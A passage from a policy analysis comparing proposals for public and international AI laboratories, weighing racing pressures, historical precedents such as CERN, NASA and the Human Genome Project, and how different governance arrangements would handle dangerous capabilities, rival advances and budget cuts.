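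Both texts weaken this reply by urging governments to hurry. CFG calls urgent action "the only way to not miss the boat", and the signatories warn that a window of opportunity is closing. A laboratory without shareholders would still answer to governments that had founded it because they feared being left behind. Those governments could put as much pressure on its managers to release a model as investors would.

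The behaviour of earlier public and mission-led bodies partly supports the reply. In September 2008, nine days after the Large Hadron Collider first ran, an electrical fault damaged dozens of its magnets. CERN kept the machine shut for more than a year and then ran it at about half its design energy. The American laboratory Fermilab was also looking for the Higgs boson at the time, with an older collider, so CERN accepted a real risk of losing the discovery. But no government thought its security depended on finding the Higgs boson first.

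The Human Genome Project reacted differently when the company Celera challenged it in 1998. Its leaders brought their deadline forward from 2005 to 2003 and decided to produce a rough draft first. They had no shareholders either, but they didn't want a company to finish before them and control the results. They still kept their rule of publishing new data within about a day. This suggests that a public body can stay open under pressure, which is encouraging for supporters of public AI, but it also shows how readily a public body can join a race.

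NASA is a more worrying example. In the 1980s it planned to fly the space shuttle up to 24 times a year while competing with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch commercial satellites. In January 1986, managers approved the launch of Challenger after a contractor's engineers had warned against flying in such cold weather, and seven people died. The commission that investigated the accident found that pressure to keep to the schedule was one of the causes. NASA then grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years.

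OpenAI is the closest precedent because it works on the same technology. It began in 2015 as a non-profit so that it would not have to make money for investors. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm, largely because, even before it had investors, it needed far more money for compute to keep up than donors would give. A public laboratory that could not persuade governments to replace its chips might turn to companies for the same reason.

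These cases suggest that public bodies can stop their work, but do so most reliably after an accident everyone can see. A test showing that a model might help someone attack a power grid is much easier to dispute than broken magnets, especially if a competitor has just released something better. Having no shareholders is therefore a real but fairly small advantage. It would matter more if the laboratory's budget did not depend on releasing models and if the people with the power to stop its work were not also responsible for its competitiveness.

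Supporters of public laboratories also argue that a careful laboratory could start a "race to the top", in which companies improve their own practices to look as responsible or to keep their researchers. This might happen, but at first the laboratory would be following the companies' example. The Centre for Future Generations wants its laboratory to build on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind because it considers them the most advanced available.

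The other reply is to include the competitors. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, describes a "CERN for AI" that would begin as a small coalition of companies and countries and grow steadily. Members would design secure chips and data centres together, speed up safety research, and agree on a plan for safely developing AI far beyond human ability. This deals with the racing objection better than adding another laboratory, because members would have less reason to fear one another. But it makes the companies partners in an institution that public AI supporters want as an alternative to them.

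### Three possible arrangements

Governments that want to serve both purposes could organise the work in at least three ways. For each arrangement, the table gives a workable decision rule, its most likely failure, and a precedent.

| Arrangement | Decision rule | Likely failure | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory with an open and a secured division | An independent safety board can move a project into the secured division or stop it, and member states can overrule the board only by a large majority | Governments that want results overrule the board or weaken its rules | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory |
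| An open research institute and a safety institute that share machines | Each institute has a fixed share of the computing time, and the operator suspends any job that shows an agreed warning sign | The institutes dispute the warning signs, or the research institute moves its work to another machine | The Hubble Space Telescope |
| An open public laboratory beside an international safety body | The laboratory publishes by default below a danger threshold, and the safety body inspects all large developers and reports to its members | Important developers or states refuse inspection | CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |

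The Centre for Future Generations has already designed most of a laboratory with two divisions. The plan's weakness is that the managers who assign programmes to a security tier all answer to the Executive Director, who could also dismiss the Director of Security. The person responsible for results would therefore control the person responsible for preventing theft. The founders could fix this by letting only the member states dismiss the Director of Security.

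Lawrence Livermore, an American government laboratory, shows that open and secret science can share a site. It designs nuclear weapons and also publishes research in many fields, including results from its fusion experiments. It is a less helpful precedent for who should be in charge, because it answers to one government. A joint laboratory would have to decide which of its member countries' citizens could enter the secured division.

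Two separately managed institutes could save money by sharing computing facilities while each kept its own purpose. Open Future reports the European Commission's estimate that each planned gigafactory would need an investment of at least €4 billion to €5 billion, and few safety institutes could afford one alone. However, the most sensitive safety work needs computers with no connection to outside networks, so the two institutes would have to divide the building physically and could not easily lend each other chips.

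NASA and the European Space Agency have shared Hubble since 1990 under an agreement that guarantees European astronomers at least 15 per cent of the observing time. A fixed share has worked well there, partly because one astronomer's observation does not endanger another's. The operator of an AI cluster would also need the right to stop a user's job, which is much more contentious than dividing up time.

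Chatham House suggests the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the United Nations climate panel as possible models for a separate safety body. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, the aviation organisation sets common standards and the climate panel assesses research, but none of them develops the technology it deals with. The Centre for Future Generations has recommended both pursuing a CERN for AI and promoting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a global safety baseline. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have signed the code. Even Hausenloy and colleagues say that a scientific observatory or an auditing body could complement MAGIC.

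Nuclear science in Europe has had separate institutions for open research and inspection since 1957, when governments founded the IAEA three years after CERN. CERN could publish everything because inspectors elsewhere dealt with the dangerous material. But the IAEA cannot close a plant by itself. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI safety body would face the same difficulty with a powerful state that refused to cooperate.

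### If a training run shows a dangerous ability

Suppose that halfway through a large training run, tests show that the model can break into bank computers without human help.

The single laboratory could respond fastest because its safety board could stop the run and move the model into the secured division the same day. Colleagues there who already knew the system could then study it. This advantage would disappear if partner universities had already received early versions.

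If the institutes shared machines, the safety institute could examine the model without anyone having to send a copy elsewhere. The operator would suspend the run if the contract listed this ability as a warning sign. If nobody had expected the ability, the research institute could insist on continuing during the legal dispute. A contract could prevent this by allowing a suspension of perhaps two weeks for any reason and requiring an agreed warning sign only for a longer one.

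An international body would probably be the slowest to react, because it would learn of the danger only from the laboratory's report or at its next inspection. Chatham House points out that aerospace companies have a legal duty to share safety information, and a similar duty would shorten the delay. Most of the biggest training runs take place inside companies, where a joint laboratory's safety board has no authority. An international body that could inspect companies might therefore prevent more harm than a very good safety board at one public laboratory, even if it reacted more slowly.

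### If a rival pulls ahead

Suppose next that an American or Chinese company releases a model a year ahead of anything the public laboratory can build.

This would be the hardest test for a single laboratory. Its managers would want to move chips from the open division to a new frontier model, and university researchers would lose their computing time first. The Centre for Future Generations' plan includes a reserve for foundational research, but this would not necessarily protect safety work. The member states might also be tempted to relax the laboratory's danger thresholds. Requiring a large majority for such a change would help if only a few governments wanted it, but would fail if the same competitor alarmed them all.

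Separate institutes would cope better. The safety institute would keep its share of the chips and have no duty to catch up with anyone. The research institute might fall behind, or buy computing time elsewhere, but it could not take the safety researchers' chips without breaking the contract.

An open laboratory beside a safety body could accept a longer lag if its purpose was science. If a rival company was based in a member state, the safety body's inspectors could check whether it had skipped tests to get ahead. If the company's government had not joined, the body could do little except warn its members. Under this arrangement, governments that wanted parity would still have no frontier model of their own. They would have to negotiate access to foreign ones, as *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* recommends, and this would be easier to start before a crisis began.

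### If the budget falls by a third

If a laboratory serving both purposes had its budget cut, the secured division's spending on guards, vetting and isolated computers would be hard to reduce. Managers would therefore look for savings among researchers, and would find it easier to defend a model with paying customers than a safety programme without them.

The Centre for Future Generations' 25 per cent reserve gives foundational work limited protection from budget cuts, because it is a share of spending. The plan includes €4.5 billion for staff over three years, of which at least €1.125 billion would go to foundational work. If the staff budget fell by a third, the guaranteed amount would fall to €750 million. A minimum in euros would protect the research better, though it would force deeper cuts elsewhere.

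EFAI would face a different problem because companies have pledged €800 million of its first €1 billion, according to Libnanews. A cut of a third would exceed the cash governments are likely to contribute, so at least one private partner would have to withdraw some money, and the partners that stayed would gain influence. To guard against this, the participating states could promise to replace part of any lost private funding. The Centre for Future Generations points to CERN, whose members commit to at least seven years of funding.

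If the two institutes shared computers, a funding cut at one would affect the other. The cost of a data centre hardly falls when one user leaves, so if the research institute lost a third of its funding, the safety institute would have to pay more or let the operator sell the unused computing time. Selling it to companies would keep the data centre running, but those customers might later expect priority.

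If the public laboratory and the safety body were separate, a budget cut to one would not automatically affect the other. The safety body would cost much less than the laboratory because it would not train frontier models. Finance ministers might still find it easy to cut, since few voters would notice if inspectors examined fewer models. A fee on very large training runs would give the body its own income, which would grow with the number of runs it had to inspect.

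The separate safety body does best in this test, and the institutes that share machines do best when a rival pulls ahead. The single laboratory is best only at reacting to a danger in its own training runs. This is a serious advantage, but governments could get much of it by placing a few of the safety body's inspectors permanently inside the public laboratory.

### Which proposals fit together

Some of the proposals could go ahead side by side, and others could share one institution if their supporters accepted a single change. The next table lists the main combinations.

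| Combination | Compatible? | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| LAION's facility and the AI Safety Project | Yes, as separate institutions | None |
| CAIRNE's research centre and the AI Safety Project | Yes, as separate institutions | None |
| The Centre for Future Generations' laboratory and an international safety body | Yes, as separate institutions | None |
| LAION's facility inside the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory | With one change | LAION accepts that models above a danger threshold stay closed |
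| CAIRNE's centre as a joint laboratory for both camps | With one change | The treaty gives an independent board the power to stop a training run |
| The multinational memo's partnership as a joint laboratory | With one change | The founding agreement gives an independent board the same power |
| Belfield's partnership and the public AI movement's aims | With one change | Universities and public services in allied countries receive guaranteed access |
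| MAGIC and any other laboratory that trains large models | No | MAGIC would have to give up its exclusive mandate |

The AI Safety Project is easy to combine with other proposals because it does not build frontier models or forbid others to do so. It would benefit from LAION's facility, since its researchers could study open models without asking a company for permission. The two might compete for staff, but this practical problem would not make them incompatible.

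Although LAION's supporters already accept that high-risk research needs secure laboratories, they would find the change asked of them harder to accept than it looks, because a danger threshold could close more and more of the laboratory's models. A yearly review of closed models by an independent panel would make the change easier to accept.

The power to stop a training run would be easy to add to both CAIRNE's centre and the memo's partnership, and neither design rules it out. The difficulty would come when the board used it. That would strain the partnership more, because its members would have joined to keep up with the frontier, whereas a research centre could lose six months on one model and still do most of its work.

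EFAI could also accommodate both camps if its statutes gave an independent board the power to stop a run or withhold a model. Its founders want less reliance on American and Chinese providers, according to Telecompaper, so the board would need protection from governments impatient for a European alternative. RAISE is further from a joint laboratory because it is mainly a network. The Centre for Future Generations has suggested that RAISE also build trustworthy general-purpose models for Europe. It would need a permanent team to do this well, since researchers in many universities would find it hard to train and secure a large model together.

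Guaranteed access to the models of Belfield's partnership might satisfy people who mainly want hospitals and universities to have good AI. It would not satisfy those who want independence from foreign states, because the American government would still make the final decisions.

MAGIC is incompatible with nearly all the other proposals because its compute cap would forbid the training runs their laboratories are meant to carry out. Its supporters could drop the monopoly and keep the safety research and strict security, but the result would be close to the secured division of an ordinary joint laboratory. They would rightly object that this leaves the AI race in place.

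A treaty that banned only the most dangerous development would be easier to reconcile with a public laboratory. The laboratory could publish models below the legal limit and study how to control stronger ones, while inspectors enforced the limit on everyone, including the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, under which countries gradually replaced chemicals that damaged the ozone layer with safer substitutes. The protocol is a better precedent for a limit combined with public research than for a monopoly, because it did not put one institution in charge of making all the world's refrigerants. It also depended on industry having substitutes to sell, whereas nobody yet has a proven safe design for very powerful AI.
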